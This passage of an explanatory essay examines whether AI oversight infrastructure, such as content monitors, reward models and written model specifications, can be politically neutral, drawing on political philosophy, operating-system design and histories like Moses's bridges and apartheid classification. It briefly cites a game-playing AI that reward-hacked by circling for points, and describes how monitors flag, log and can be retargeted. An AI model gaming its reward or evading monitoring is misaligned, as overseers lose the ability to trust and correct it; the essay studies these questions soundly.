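# Can AI oversight infrastructure be politically neutral?

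## What AI oversight infrastructure is and what neutrality could mean

AI oversight infrastructure is the tools, standards and organisations that people use to make AI systems follow rules and to check that they do. It includes the software that monitors what users type into a chatbot, the tests that a company runs before it releases a model, the documents that explain how to run those tests, and the offices that employ the testers. Some oversight is already a legal duty. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). Laws like this apply to people who vote for opposite parties, as does the monitoring on any chatbot they both use.

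Many people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, think that a large part of the oversight everyone has to share can be politically neutral. In their view, engineers can build machinery that makes a system follow rules, while society argues separately about what the rules should say. The philosopher Iason Gabriel calls this view the simple thesis. Its critics, who often come from science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how technical and social choices shape each other, hold that the machinery already contains some of the choices people are arguing about. If the two tasks can be separated, a socialist and a conservative can support the same machinery and argue only about the rules. Otherwise, anyone who accepts the machinery also accepts some of another person's politics.

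### The layers of oversight

Oversight begins in training. A company starts with a specification, the written rules or examples that describe how its AI system should behave, then trains the system to follow it. In one common method, people pick the better of two answers to the same question. The company uses many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. If it scores one answer *a* and the other *b*, a standard formula predicts that a share of 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)) of the judges will prefer the first. The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and predicts that about 73% will choose the higher-scoring answer when it leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The main model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the main model towards answers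 that score well. Developers can also have another AI model do some of the judging by comparing answers against the written specification.

The score is only a stand-in for what people want. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) recounts how a system learned to maximise its points in the racing game CoastRunners. It drove in circles, crashing into obstacles and collecting points, and never finished the race. Training can go wrong like this without anyone noticing at the time, which is one reason to check a system again once people are using it.

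Monitors, which are software and often AI models themselves, do part of that checking by watching an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flagging some of them. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do. For example, testers might send it several hundred requests for help with fraud and count how often it complies. In an audit, an outsider examines the company's tests, records and procedures. Technical standards set shared terms, test methods and record formats, so that a pass at one company means roughly what it means at another. The bodies that run this infrastructure include companies' own safety teams, independent testers, standards organisations and regulators.

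People work at every layer, with different powers. Gaube and her colleagues define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when there is a risk of harm. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. In a hospital, a radiologist may correct a single AI-written report before it affects a patient. A system designer looks for a decline in accuracy over many cases and retrains the model. A compliance officer, reading patient reports, can order the retraining. Gaube and her colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A description of an oversight system therefore has to cover who may intervene and with what authority, as well as what the software can detect.

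### The path of a flagged request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to stop the police from tracking a phone on the way to a demonstration, and the company behind the chatbot runs a monitor on every message.

Before the monitor could work, the company needed a list of forbidden categories. Suppose one entry is "help with evading law enforcement". Someone chose to include it, and chose that wording over something narrower, such as "help with escaping arrest for a violent crime", which would not have covered the phone question.

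The company then had to turn the phrase into something software can apply. It gathered thousands of messages, and people or another AI model labelled each one as inside or outside the category. A message about hiding from an arrest warrant is easy to label. A message about phone tracking is harder, because one labeller may see a lawful protester who values privacy while another sees a rioter making preparations. Either the company's instructions or a majority vote has to settle the disagreement, and the monitor learns from the resulting label.

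The monitor gives the message a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a closer resemblance to the forbidden examples, and flags it if the score passes a threshold. If the message scores 0.72, the monitor flags it at a threshold of 0.7 but lets it through at 0.8. Lowering the threshold catches more people who mean harm but also stops more people who don't.

The company also chose what happens when the monitor flags a message. The chatbot might refuse, or give only general advice about phone privacy. The company might send the message to a human reviewer, suspend the account, or tell the police. A call to the police would affect this user far more than a refusal, even though the monitor's score is the same in both cases.

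The monitor also writes the message, the score and the account name to a log. Engineers need these records to find mistakes, and auditors need them to check the company's claims. Police investigating the demonstration may want them too. Somebody has to decide who can read the log and how long the company keeps it.

Finally, the list can change. The company's policy staff might drop the category, a business customer might ask for a new one, or a government might order one. With new labelled examples, the same software could flag something different, such as criticism of a head of state. Using an existing enforcement system for rules its makers did not have in mind is called retargeting, and whoever controls the list has the power to do it.

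The two-part picture of alignment comes with no official sorting of these choices, but its logic suggests one.

| Choice | What it settles for the phone question | Place in the two-part picture |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden categories | Whether "evading law enforcement" is on the list, and how broadly | Values |
| Labelled examples | Whether the question counts as a case of it | Unclear: they express the rule, but engineers handle them as training data |
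| Threshold | How high a score produces a flag | Machinery |
| Response to a flag | Refusal, review, suspension or a report | Values, with machinery to carry it out |
| Access to the log | Whether engineers, auditors or police can read it | Usually machinery, as part of security design |
| Authority over the list | Whether the company, a customer or a government can change it | Values, as a decision for society |

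The labelled examples are hard to classify. A developer who does not want to write down a moral theory can let a system learn from human conduct or feedback instead, but Gabriel and Ghazavi point out that someone must still choose the data and justify the choice. A defender of the two-part picture can accept this and count the examples as values, since they are part of the specification even though they are not written as sentences. The threshold is harder to count as a value, because engineers usually set it while measuring how well the monitor works.

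### What "political" means here

A choice is political, in the sense used here, when it settles who gets what, or who decides, among people who disagree, even if no party or election is involved. The phone category settles who gets help from the chatbot, and control of the list settles who decides. An engineer who fixes a fault that was deleting log entries at random has probably not made a political choice, unless somebody had reason to want the entries gone. Whether a chatbot's answers lean left or right is a separate matter, because a company could use an even-handed monitor on a slanted chatbot, or the reverse.

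Few people on either side doubt that choosing values for AI is political in this sense. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that reasonable people hold different moral views and that evidence and reason are unlikely to make them all accept one theory. People must therefore find principles together unless some are to impose their views on the rest. They also report a complaint that the AI ethics guidelines written by public and private bodies converge on words such as fairness, privacy and transparency, but the people who took part in writing them do not represent everyone the technology affects. This complaint is about who decides, so it would stand even if the guidelines were entirely sensible. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) draws on 172 research papers to define value alignment, and its definition includes balancing the "conflicting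 ethical and political demands" that come from different groups' values. The two sides disagree about how much these political choices affect the threshold, the log and the rest of the oversight machinery.

### Senses of neutrality

Political philosophers have debated a similar question about the state for about fifty years. Liberal neutrality is the idea that a government should be neutral between its citizens' "conceptions of the good", their views of what makes a life worth living. The distinctions from that debate also apply to AI if we substitute a company or regulator for the state and political positions for conceptions of the good.

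The clearest schema for the different senses of neutrality comes from the political theorist Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012). The state adopts policy P with intentions I, and can expect it to have effects E. A person who calls a policy neutral may be referring to the intentions, the policy itself or the expected effects.

An oversight system is neutral in aim when its makers did not design it to help or harm any political position. The liberal philosopher John Rawls claimed neutrality of aim for his theory of justice, but not neutrality of effect. Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, follows Rawls in holding that no feasible law affects every way of life equally, and cites a case in which laws described as neutral in aim had very unequal effects. In 1990 the United States Supreme Court upheld the denial of unemployment benefits to Native Americans who had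 lost their jobs for using peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, in religious rituals. The Court reasoned that the drug laws were neutral in aim because nobody had designed them to burden a religion. But the laws severely burdened this religion, and Freeman faults the majority opinion for not considering whether enforcing them against rituals served any compelling purpose.

Patten has a different objection, that judging neutrality by the state's intentions permits too much. A government might make the majority's church official without any view on whether its teachings are true, because citizens will then find the state more legitimate and obey it more readily. Its aim and justification are both public order, yet the state has plainly preferred one religion. Defenders of neutrality can answer with a stricter rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political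 Philosophy* describes a version that also forbids the state to pursue a neutral end by deliberately promoting one permissible conception of the good over others.

Neutrality of effect concerns E, and a system has it when it leaves no position or group better or worse placed than another. Joseph Raz, a critic of liberal neutrality, used a similar standard, under which a neutral party helps or hinders both sides equally. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa 2010) discusses Raz's example of Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. In the example, Uruguay trades with neither country but could sell both a useful commodity that only one of them lacks. If the baseline is its existing trade, Uruguay stays neutral by selling nothing. If the baseline is what it could have done, selling nothing hinders the country with the shortage. Raz concluded that different baselines lead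 to conflicting judgments and that there is no rational ground for preferring one of them. Wojciech Sadurski replied that countries at war have rational expectations about who will supply them, and that these expectations fix the baseline. Iwasa answers that expectations also vary with people's assumptions. The chatbot's monitor raises the same difficulty, because a refusal to answer the phone question is a loss for protesters compared with having no monitor, but a gain compared with last year's monitor if that one also suspended their accounts.

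Even with an agreed baseline, almost no policy passes this test. Patten adopts a point from Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), that when the law protects basic liberties, dull and unpopular ways of life lose followers whom a more coercive society would have kept. If freedom of religion and speech fails the test, the test is of little use for telling good policies from bad ones. Iwasa accepts the strict standard and concludes that political neutrality is nearly unattainable. If one citizen wants –4 units of some good and another wants 6, the state can provide 1, which is five units from each. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, no number is equally far from all three. The arithmetic is correct, but it rules out neutrality only if neutrality means equal distance from everyone's wishes, which is more than most of its defenders have asked for.

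Patten's own proposal is neutrality of treatment, which the state achieves when its policies are equally accommodating of rival conceptions of the good. He compares a philanthropist who gives two projects the same sum with one who gives whatever sums will make them equally successful. The first philanthropist illustrates neutrality of treatment, and the second illustrates neutrality of effect. In another of his examples, a town opens a field to any team sport, so softball players and cricketers have the same right to book it. This policy is neutral in treatment but not in effect, because the town has many softball players and too few cricketers for a proper game.

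The monitor on the chatbot can split in the same way. Assume that its makers wanted only to reduce crime, and that they apply one list and one threshold to every user. It is then neutral in aim and in treatment, if treatment means applying the same procedure to every position or group. Now let one political movement work mainly through street demonstrations while its rivals rely on lobbying. Most of the refusals fall on the demonstrators. (Patten's own notion of treatment is a little wider than "same procedure". A town that builds a skateboard park for some residents can also treat the others equally by building comparable rinks and squash courts.)

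Zellentin (2009), in *Neutrality as a Twofold Concept*, distinguishes neutrality of impact, neutrality as equality of opportunity and neutrality of justification, and holds that what neutrality requires depends largely on the context. Raz uses a borrowed story to argue that a person can be neutral and still be unfair. Two children each ask their father for support in a quarrel, and the older, stronger child wins whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally.

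For Patten, neutrality of treatment is a weighty reason that other weighty reasons can defeat, and the state does not owe it to people whose conception of the good is hostile to the self-determination of others. He bases it on a value that is not itself neutral, a fair opportunity for each person to pursue the life they favour. He sees nothing incoherent in having a non-neutral reason to be neutral. For example, the United States might stay neutral between Denmark and Norway because it wants to keep Sweden's friendship. By the same reasoning, a company's commercial motive for running an even-handed monitor does not make the monitor less even-handed.

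Content indifference, by contrast, is a property of a method more than of anyone's conduct. A method has it when it works equally well whatever values or rules people give it. The reward model comes close. If every judge reversed every choice, each score would change its sign, and the formula would fit the reversed choices just as well. Experiments would have to show whether the main model would then learn the reversed values just as easily. A content-indifferent method can still serve a partisan purpose, since a government could train a monitor to find one party's leaflets and ignore everyone else's. Conversely, a spam filter that can detect only spam cannot enforce any other rule, but it may still treat every sender alike.

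## The view that enforcement machinery and values can be separated

The simple thesis, as Gabriel describes it in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), is that engineers can solve the technical problem of alignment in a way that lets people "'load' whatever system of principles or values that we like later on". Gabriel adds that some who hold this view also tacitly assume that the philosophical questions can be delayed. He doubts the thesis because today's training methods may suit some moral theories better than others.

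The argument for the thesis has four steps:

1. An alignment method takes a specification as its input and makes a model comply with it.
2. Nothing in the method depends on which rules the specification contains.
3. The same method would therefore make the model comply with a different specification.
4. People can therefore argue about the rules somewhere else, and the engineers who build the method take no side.

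Suppose a company trains its chatbot with a grading program that receives the specification, a question and the chatbot's answer, and returns a mark for compliance. For the question about stopping the police from tracking a phone, one version of the specification allows advice on phone privacy at demonstrations and another forbids it. The company can switch between them by replacing one text file. The code that collects answers, marks them and adjusts the chatbot stays the same, and the engineer who maintains it doesn't need to have read either version.

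The move from step 2 to step 3 needs evidence. A thermostat can be set to any temperature on its dial, but the boiler may heat the house to 21 degrees and never reach 35. Likewise, a training method might be usable with any specification but teach some better than others. Suppose a model trained on a socialist's specification complies with it on 95% of test requests, and a model trained the same way on a conservative's specification complies on 80%. The method works for both, but the conservative's model breaks its rules four times as often.

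Defenders of separation can therefore mean at least three things.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Most methods are reusable | Many ordinary specifications that the usual methods fail to teach |
| No technical choice affects which values prevail | One technical choice that leaves some values better placed than others |
| The value questions can wait | Work done in the meantime that enforces contested rules, or makes some answers harder to adopt later |

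The claim about technical choices is much stronger than the claim about reuse, as the 95% and 80% figures illustrate. Grietzer (2024), in an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, uses the term "content indifference" for the assumption that the two problems can be fully separated. He criticises this assumption, which he attributes to a school of thought that formed at the University of California, Berkeley, in the late 2010s. He thinks it has lost ground in technical research but still shapes how people discuss AI strategy.

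Waiting is a separate matter again. Even a perfectly content-indifferent method needs some rules on the day a company releases a product.

### Mechanism and policy in operating systems

Engineers were separating rules from machinery long before anyone trained a chatbot. An operating system divides a computer's processors and memory among its programs. In the early 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hydra, the kernel (the innermost part) of an operating system for a machine that combined as many as 16 small computers. In *HYDRA*, Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974) complained that existing systems were hard to adapt, partly because their designers had mixed mechanisms with policies.

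A policy decides what should happen, and a mechanism carries it out. When several programs need one processor, the scheduler, which is policy, decides which program runs next, and the dispatcher, which is mechanism, switches the processor to it. The textbook chapter *The Hydra System* explains that the designers of the Hydra operating system kept low-level dispatching in the kernel and let users build schedulers outside it, possibly several at once.

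Wulf and his colleagues argued that separation "leaves the complex decisions in the hands of the person who should make them", meaning the designer of the higher-level system. They treated security the same way. The kernel could check whether a program had permission to use a file, but whoever built on top of it set the rules about passwords. They even kept "ownership" out of the kernel, because building it in would have ruled out some kinds of secure system. This is good evidence that designers can make machinery serve more policies by finding and removing built-in assumptions. Similarly, Gabriel thinks the simple thesis may still identify a good design principle for AI, "value-open design", that developers have to work towards on purpose.

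In 1975, Levin and colleagues described Hydra's kernel as "(almost) entirely" mechanism. The kernel kept policies only for settling conflicting requests for physical resources, and only as far as necessary to guarantee fairness. But fairness can mean different things. If one user runs nine programs and another runs one, the first user gets 90% of the processor when time is divided equally among programs, but only half when it is divided equally between users.

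*Transforming Policies into Mechanisms with Infokernel* (Arpaci-Dusseau et al., 2003) argues that policy and mechanism cannot be cleanly separated in practice. Even putting a program in a queue requires deciding where it goes. The paper quotes an admission by Levin's team that "the decision to exclude certain policies" is itself a policy of the kernel. Yet its experiments are encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse machinery. The researchers changed Linux to expose more about its internal workings, which took only tens or hundreds of lines of code in each case. Outside programs could then steer its built-in policies for storing files, scheduling the disk and managing network traffic. This worked less well when the desired policy was very different from the built-in one. For example, a rule for discarding the most recently used data first was hard to imitate accurately on top of Linux's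 own rule.

The history of operating systems therefore suggests that most methods are reusable, but that some technical choices matter. It also gives little support for postponing the choice of values, since a computer with a dispatcher but no scheduler cannot choose which program to run.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

Within AI alignment, the separation owes much to the researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he called an AI system aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He distinguished the problem of building such a system from the problem of working out which thing is right. If a system buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned because his definition concerns its motives, not its knowledge. An aligned system can also make moral mistakes. In a 2021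 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property "intent alignment".

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways of dividing the problem of getting AI to behave as people want. Developers can aim for a system that intends to do what a person wants and then make it competent, or they can define an objective that captures what people want and then optimise the system to achieve it. The second approach is closer to the simple thesis, because the objective is an obvious place to put values. It is also riskier if the objective is wrong, because the system will pursue the mistake, whereas a system with the right intentions may still do harm by accident.

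Christiano's definition leaves open who H is. H could be a Green mayor or a nationalist president, so the definition suits people who want to keep politics out of the technical problem. But a definition cannot show that any training method works equally well for both politicians, and Christiano did not claim that it does. He called the definition "extremely imprecise" and counted clarifying "what H wants" as part of the alignment problem, which leaves engineers with at least one question about values.

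His reasons for drawing the line where he did give some support to delay. He thought that broader definitions of alignment include problems that are much less urgent and probably need totally different techniques. Gabriel mentions a related idea, that humanity might identify the true moral theory after a period of "long reflection", perhaps with help from more powerful AI. If so, a system that reliably tries to help would be worth having before anyone has settled the hardest moral questions. This is a reasonable argument about the order in which to do research. A laboratory can study obedience with a rule that nobody cares about, such as never mentioning elephants, but a company with a million users has to answer the phone question today, even if only by refusing.

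### The thesis that technology is neutral

Some philosophers have held that technology in general is morally and politically neutral. On this view, a knife can be used to kill an innocent person or to prepare food for a hungry one, and only the use is good or bad. Most philosophers of technology now reject this view. Heyndels finds explicit defences of it rare and names one clear example, Joseph Pitt's *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014).

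Pitt challenges people who find values in a piece of technology to say whether they are making a factual claim with consequences in the world or using a figure of speech. This is a fair question to ask about AI oversight. A monitor is a file of numbers and instructions, and anyone who calls it conservative should be able to say what it would do differently if it were not. Sometimes they can, for example by showing that a lower threshold would flag more demonstrators and hardly any lobbyists.

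A follower of Pitt could reply that the values belong to the person who chose the threshold. The two sides may then agree on everything that happened and disagree only about whether to call the monitor or its makers political. For a socialist and a conservative deciding whether to share a monitor, that choice of label matters less than whom the monitor flags.

The neutrality thesis is also too weak to show that enforcement machinery can be separated from values. It applies equally to a monitor that can enforce any rule and to one that can detect only one party's leaflets. So even if Pitt is right, a method may not be reusable, and technical choices may still affect which values prevail. His thesis is better suited to deciding whom to blame, because it focuses on the people who build and use a system and does not let them blame the machine.

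### Training against a written document

The most persuasive example of separation today is a model that learns its rules from a text. Anthropic introduced one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022. The company wrote a list of principles, the "constitution". A model drafted an answer to a request, criticised the draft against one of the principles and rewrote it, and Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. Anthropic used these choices, instead of human judgments about harmlessness, to train a reward model.

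OpenAI followed in 2024 with deliberative alignment. A model received a request along with the relevant safety rules, and reasoned about how the rules applied before answering. Another model, which was also given the rules, scored the results. OpenAI then trained a model on the best examples with the rules removed from the request, so that it would learn to recall and apply them unprompted. Reinforcement learning came next, again with a grader that was given the rules.

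Both methods use the text at a few known points, so someone who wants different values can replace the text there and leave everything else unchanged. This makes them working software examples of the four-step argument.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, extends the idea to a whole product line. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". The company tries to keep training recipes out of it, because a recipe may change when the desired behaviour does not. OpenAI can therefore change its methods while keeping the same values, whereas the simple thesis is about using one method for different values.

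Users can set some values without any model training. The Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. A user cannot override the ban on helping to make a bomb, but can override the default rule against abuse by asking the chatbot for joking insults. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

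The Spec also contains worked examples, which are easy to reverse. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI marks an answer that helps with the plan as compliant, and one that first asks the user to address ethical concerns as a violation. An anti-smoking campaigner might want the labels swapped. If they were, the same training and testing could proceed with the opposite rule.

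On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* shows that an earlier version had whole sections on the subject. OpenAI also added a section on human oversight. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news article, the model should stay correctable and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

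A company's ability to rewrite its rules and carry on training mainly shows that its methods can be reused for fairly similar rules, though it may seem to confirm the simple thesis. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and judged them philosophically and practically similar. The revision therefore provides little evidence about whether OpenAI could train a model on the values of, say, a theocracy with equal success.

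Editing the text is also easier than changing the model. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI also asks models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The more a model relies on judgment, the harder it is to predict a new rule's effect from the text alone.

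OpenAI adds that no single method teaches every behaviour in the Spec. Safety boundaries, personality and the expression of uncertainty often need different techniques and fail in different ways. Taken literally, this contradicts step 2 of the argument, since the choice of method depends partly on what the rule is about. A defender can answer that rival political rules are usually rules of the same type. For example, a rule allowing advice about phone tracking and a rule banning it are both safety boundaries, so the same technique might teach either. This is plausible for two opposite rules but less obvious for two whole political outlooks, since one might consist of a few strict prohibitions and the other of many considerations to balance.

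### Why people want the separation

The simplest reason to separate the two is division of labour. People who train models well may know little about law or moral philosophy, and a shared document lets specialists work together without learning each other's jobs. OpenAI uses the Spec this way. Anyone at the company can propose changes, and research, policy, legal and communications staff all contribute. The arrangement requires only that methods be reusable. If the engineers find a rule hard to teach, they can tell the people who wrote it.

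Separating enforcement machinery from values could also let political opponents cooperate. In the AXRP interview, Christiano described a stereotypical bad case in which an AI system tries to make as many paperclips as possible while humanity wants to flourish. Neither a socialist nor a conservative gains anything from that system, so both have a reason to fund methods that make AI follow rules, perhaps even if the methods somewhat favour one side. Suppose each side's model would comply with its rules on 30% of requests without the shared machinery, but with it the socialist's would comply on 95% and the conservative's on 80%. Both would be better off, but the conservative may still refuse if staying level with the socialist matters more than the improvement. Cooperation can therefore survive some technical choices that favour one side, but the people at a disadvantage will want to know how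 large it is. OpenAI reports that its staff often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely, though colleagues at one company probably disagree less to begin with than rival parties do.

The third attraction is that engineers would have less power over everyone else's values. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers to let people give most of the directions, within limits. This reason depends on the strongest claim, that no technical choice affects which values prevail, because engineers keep some power over values through any choice that does. A written specification also gives power to whoever edits it, and OpenAI both edits the Model Spec and trains the models.

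None of these reasons requires putting off the value questions. If two groups can work separately, they can also work at the same time.

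## The view that the machinery carries political choices

Critics who find political choices in the machinery itself often start from the political theorist Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner makes two claims. The first is that a design can settle a dispute, because an engineer can build in one answer to a question that people might otherwise have argued over. The second is that some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, a particular arrangement of power, whoever designs them.

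### Tomato harvesters and nuclear weapons

Researchers at the University of California began work on a mechanical tomato harvester in the late 1940s. The machine cuts the plants and shakes off the fruit in one pass. Ordinary tomatoes bruised, so breeders produced tougher ones with less taste. By Winner's figures, a harvester cost more than $50,000 and saved $5 to $7 a ton compared with picking by hand. At a saving of $6 a ton, a farm had to harvest over 8,000 tons to earn back the price, so the machine suited large farms much better than small ones. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, though total production rose. By the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs.

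Winner did not think anyone had plotted against small farmers or pickers. The harvester was neutral in aim, and arguably in treatment, since any grower could buy one, but it was far from neutral in effect. The end of the Bracero programme in 1964 also contributed to that effect. The programme had brought Mexican labourers to US farms, and growers who lost those workers had a new reason to buy machines. Even so, without any vote, the machine's cost helped determine which farms survived.

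Winner's clearest case of a technology that requires a form of power is the atomic bomb. A state that owns one needs a strict chain of command, because the weapon is too dangerous for the soldiers guarding it to control by vote. Winner distinguishes such requirements from looser compatibility, such as the fit that supporters of solar power see between solar panels and local self-government. He also asks whether the effect stays inside the system or spreads to the society around it. Britain and the Soviet Union both kept tight control over their warheads, but only Britain held free elections.

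An oversight system for AI has at least one requirement of this kind. A company's monitor can stop a dangerous answer only if the company can inspect the conversation and has the authority to interrupt it. An independent inspector could hold part of that authority instead of the company. But a person who thinks nobody should have such access to private conversations has a political objection to the monitor itself, whatever categories it blocks.

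### The low bridges of Long Island

Winner's main example of a deliberate political design has held up less well. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's park and road building from the 1920s onwards, built about 200 low overpasses above the parkways on Long Island. According to Winner, Moses made them too low for buses to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from places such as Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*.

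The sociologist Bernward Joerges re-examined Caro's evidence in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) and found that it rested on two conversations. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, recalled an order to build the bridges low. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, told Caro how he had measured a bridge with a yardstick and guessed why it was low. Joerges also learned that American parkways in general barred trucks and buses, a rule dating from the carriage drives of the nineteenth century. Buses could still take Long Island's ordinary roads, and a railway had served the island since 1877. Moses told the mayor in 1951 that an 80-cent fare was keeping low-income families from the beaches.

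The story had also become distorted as people retold it. In one German version, Moses is an architect and the parkways are the only way to reach the sea. Even Winner puts the bridges over a different road, the Long Island Expressway, in the preface to the second edition of his book *The Whale and the Reactor*.

The historian Vincent Cannato has since added to the case against it in an opinion article, *Buttigieg's 'Systemic Racism' Claim Is the Leftist Myth About Robert Moses*. He cites a 1937 timetable that lists several daily bus routes from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach. He also points out that less than 5% of the city's residents were Black in 1930, so a barrier to buses would mostly have kept out working-class white people.

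Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper (1999) took neither side, arguing in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* that technology "does and does not have politics". They treated the bridges as an "urban legend", a story that keeps changing and that no amount of research will settle. In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) replied that Moses's intentions played no significant part in his argument, and that he doubted Winner's claim for every technical artefact, not only the bridges.

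Woolgar and Cooper are right that a structure is poor evidence of its designer's motives. In Domus' *Bruno Latour* (2022), the sociologist gives the example of Parisian apartment houses with back stairs that kept servants apart from their employers. The architects never expected that students would later use those stairs. But a bus too tall for a bridge cannot pass under it, however anyone interprets the bridge.

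In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University who had long doubted the story, measured the 20 original overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway and compared them with 20 on other parkways of the period. The Southern State's averaged 107.6 inches eastbound, and four were under 96 inches (8 feet), according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*. Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked* reports that the highest figure in the comparison was 123.2 inches, for the Saw Mill River Parkway in Westchester County. Campanella concluded that Shapiro had been right.

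Another historian, Peter Shulman, was not persuaded. A modern bus is about 118 inches tall, and Shulman thought it would have no safe clearance on the Saw Mill either. A bus has to clear the lowest bridge on its route, not just the average one. But his objection depends heavily on how tall buses were in the 1920s, which he did not know. Kenneth Jackson, a historian of New York, offered another explanation, which was that the landscape architect in charge of the designs had attributed the height to cost. The builders in Westchester would have wanted to save money too, so cost does not explain the gap by itself.

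Campanella's figures support one part of Shapiro's story, that Moses built unusually low bridges, but they cannot show why he did. Campanella has since widened the charge. He told Newsday, in *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*, that many American highways have racism, or "more accurately" classism, built into them because planners chose routes where land was cheap.

If Caro was wrong about Moses's motive, Winner loses his best example of someone deliberately building a structure to produce a political result. His harvester example still stands because it doesn't require anyone to have intended the result, and his argument about nuclear weapons doesn't depend on Moses. Winner also wrote in the same essay that the most important cases go beyond the division between intended and unintended effects.

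Caro described a second way of keeping people out, with two city officials as his sources. Buses needed a permit to enter the state parks, and Black groups found permits very hard to get. This fits Joerges's theory that a structure has the effects people with authority give it. A defender of separation could cite the permits, because a new parks commissioner could have changed the rules in a day. But no commissioner could have let tall buses onto the Southern State without rebuilding it. Officials can repaint a sign to ban trucks and admit buses, but a low bridge stops both. So even an innocent design can limit the rules people can adopt later.

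### Infrastructure and classification under apartheid

People who study infrastructure look more at the standards, forms and habits that a working system depends on than at single designs. In 1996 Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder published a study of the Worm Community System, software that let geneticists in scattered laboratories share data on a worm. The designers had consulted the biologists at length, and the biologists liked the result. But many had trouble signing on and using it, and a good number turned to the new World Wide Web instead.

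Star and Ruhleder concluded that infrastructure is a relation between a system and the practices of the people around it. A program that helps a laboratory with a computer specialist can hinder a laboratory that lacks one. They also observed that new infrastructure grows on an "installed base" of older equipment and conventions and inherits its limits. An AI monitor can inherit limits in the same way. If its makers start from an existing collection of "toxic" comments, they adopt the labellers' judgments.

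In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Star and Geoffrey Bowker argue that every classification favours some points of view and silences others, and that it can twist the lives of people who do not fit. One of their main cases is racial classification in apartheid South Africa.

South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 required the state to register everyone as white, Native or Coloured. It defined a white person as someone who obviously looked white or was generally accepted as white, excluding anyone who looked white but was generally accepted as Coloured. A Native was someone who was, or was generally accepted as, a member of an African "aboriginal race or tribe". Anyone else was Coloured. Under other laws, a person's registered race decided where they could live, which schools they could attend and whom they could marry.

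Parliament had not explained what "obviously" white looked like, or whether the acceptance that counted was that of neighbours, employers or family, so officials had to decide. They took the first classifications from the 1951 census, and people who objected could go before a board. Boards asked about friends and relatives, and heard barbers testify about the texture of people's hair. Some officials pushed a pencil into a person's hair to see whether it fell out, a test the Act did not include.

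Sandra Laing was born in 1955 to parents whom the state had registered as white. She had darker skin and curlier hair than they did. In 1966 her school expelled her and the authorities reclassified her as Coloured, so at ten she belonged to a different legal race from her parents. Her father went to court and lost. In 1967 parliament changed the law to give more weight to descent, so the authorities reclassified her as white.

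Bowker and Star describe how race classification under apartheid mixed two methods. Officials could check whether a person had certain required features, such as two parents registered as white, or judge how closely the person resembled a typical member of a group. They could use whichever method suited them, which made their decisions hard to challenge. AI oversight also mixes the two, because a written specification works like a list of required features, while a monitor trained on labelled messages classifies by resemblance.

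Parliament had not settled every case of who counted as white, so clerks had to decide, and their decisions were political by any standard. The case therefore counts against the idea that a society can finish its rules first and then hand them to staff who merely apply them. A defender of separation can fairly say that the evil lay in the law, since the forms and identity numbers could have served a decent state just as well, and that the clerks' decisions were part of making the law. But the staff were still making those decisions. Someone who has to label the question about phone tracking is in the same position, with far less at stake.

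### Training by reward and moral theory

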